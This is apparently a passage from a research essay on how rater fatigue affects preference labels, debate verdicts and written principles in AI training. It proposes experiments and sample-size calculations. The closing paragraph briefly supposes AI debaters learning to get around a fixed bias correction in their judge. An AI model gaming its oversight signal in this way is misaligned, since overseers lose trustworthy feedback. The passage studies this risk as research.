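Staggered shifts can help debate more than preference learning. Suppose five judges vote on each debate, and each is wrong 15% of the time when rested and 40% when tired, which they are for the last quarter of a shift. If all five work the same shift, the majority is wrong in 9.9% of debates. If their shifts are staggered so that their tired periods are independent, this falls to 6.8% without reducing anyone's hours. In preference learning with one label per pair, staggering leaves the error rate at 21%, because tired people still provide a quarter of the labels, but it prevents any single topic from getting all the tired labels.

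Shuffling the material has a similar limit. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* points out that when items appear in random order, an annotator whose judgments drift shifts the rate of "annoying" labels for every group of papers alike. Comparisons between groups are therefore safer than the rates themselves. Shuffling is enough for a developer comparing how annoying people find two models, but not for one who will block any answer above a fixed score.

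On balance, changes to raters' work are more likely to carry over between methods than corrections made when analysing the labels, because they require fewer things to stay the same. Their main disadvantage is that they can't repair existing data, whereas a developer can reanalyse old labels if someone kept the timestamps and rater identifiers.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could test most of the transfer argument by studying rested and fatigued participants on three tasks: comparing responses, judging debates and writing principles. Rested participants would work at the start of a day, and fatigued ones would do the same task after six hours of ordinary rating work. The researchers would assign conditions at random, pay everyone the same, and ask how tired people felt, which the annotation studies described earlier did not do.

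Comparisons and debates would use the same kind of material. In half of the items, a careful, rested panel would have judged the two sides equally good, but one would be shorter. These items would show whether raters favour a particular length. In the other half, one side would be clearly better, sometimes the longer and sometimes the shorter, to show whether fatigue makes people less consistent. For the third task, each participant would write one principle from the same brief, and a fixed AI judge would apply it to the same response pairs.

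Small shifts need large samples. To detect a change from 50% to 53% with 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent judgements in each condition is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350

Judgements from the same rater are not independent. If each rater gives 20 judgements and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which raises the requirement to about 12,600 judgements per condition. Testing one task under two conditions would therefore take 1,260 raters, or 630 per condition.

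Testing the same people both rested and tired would need far fewer raters, because a rater's lasting preferences cancel when the researchers compare that person's choices in the two conditions. About 200 raters would then be enough for one task, each giving 20 judgements rested and 20 tired, on separate days. The number would rise to about 280 if fatigue affects people differently, with individual shifts typically ten points above or below the average. The drifting workers in the image-labelling data are a reason to plan for the larger figure.

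The sample size for principles needs a separate calculation that counts authors. An AI judge can apply one principle to thousands of pairs, but all those choices depend on one author's wording. If authors typically differ by ten points in how often their principle leads the judge to choose the shorter answer, detecting a three-point shift takes about 175 authors per condition.

Showing that two tasks differ also takes more data than detecting a shift in one. If fatigue moves preference labels by three points and debate verdicts by none, detecting that difference takes about 8,700 independent judgements per condition, twice as many as detecting the shift in preference labels alone. If 4,350 independent judgements per condition showed no change in a task, the 95% interval would extend about two points either way, which would rule out a shift of three points or more.

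To test the correction, the researchers would estimate it from half of the raters who compared responses. They would then apply it unchanged to the other half, to a new subject, to single scores and to debate verdicts, and report the share of the shift it removed in each case. In a third condition, fatigued people would take a long break or switch tasks before judging, which would test rest and rotation in the same way.

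Mood would be harder to study in this way than ordinary fatigue, and less safe to start with, because the stress experiment that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose could harm some participants. They also suggest comparing raters with and without clinical training in regulating their emotions.

Testing the premise about steering would require training debaters. Once researchers knew how much fatigue shifts human verdicts, they could build a bias of the same size into an AI judge and train debaters against it. One training run would keep the original correction throughout, and another would re-estimate it at regular intervals from new debates. If the debaters learned to get around the fixed correction but not the updated one, a developer could still use corrections in debate, but would have to keep paying people to judge anchor debates throughout training.
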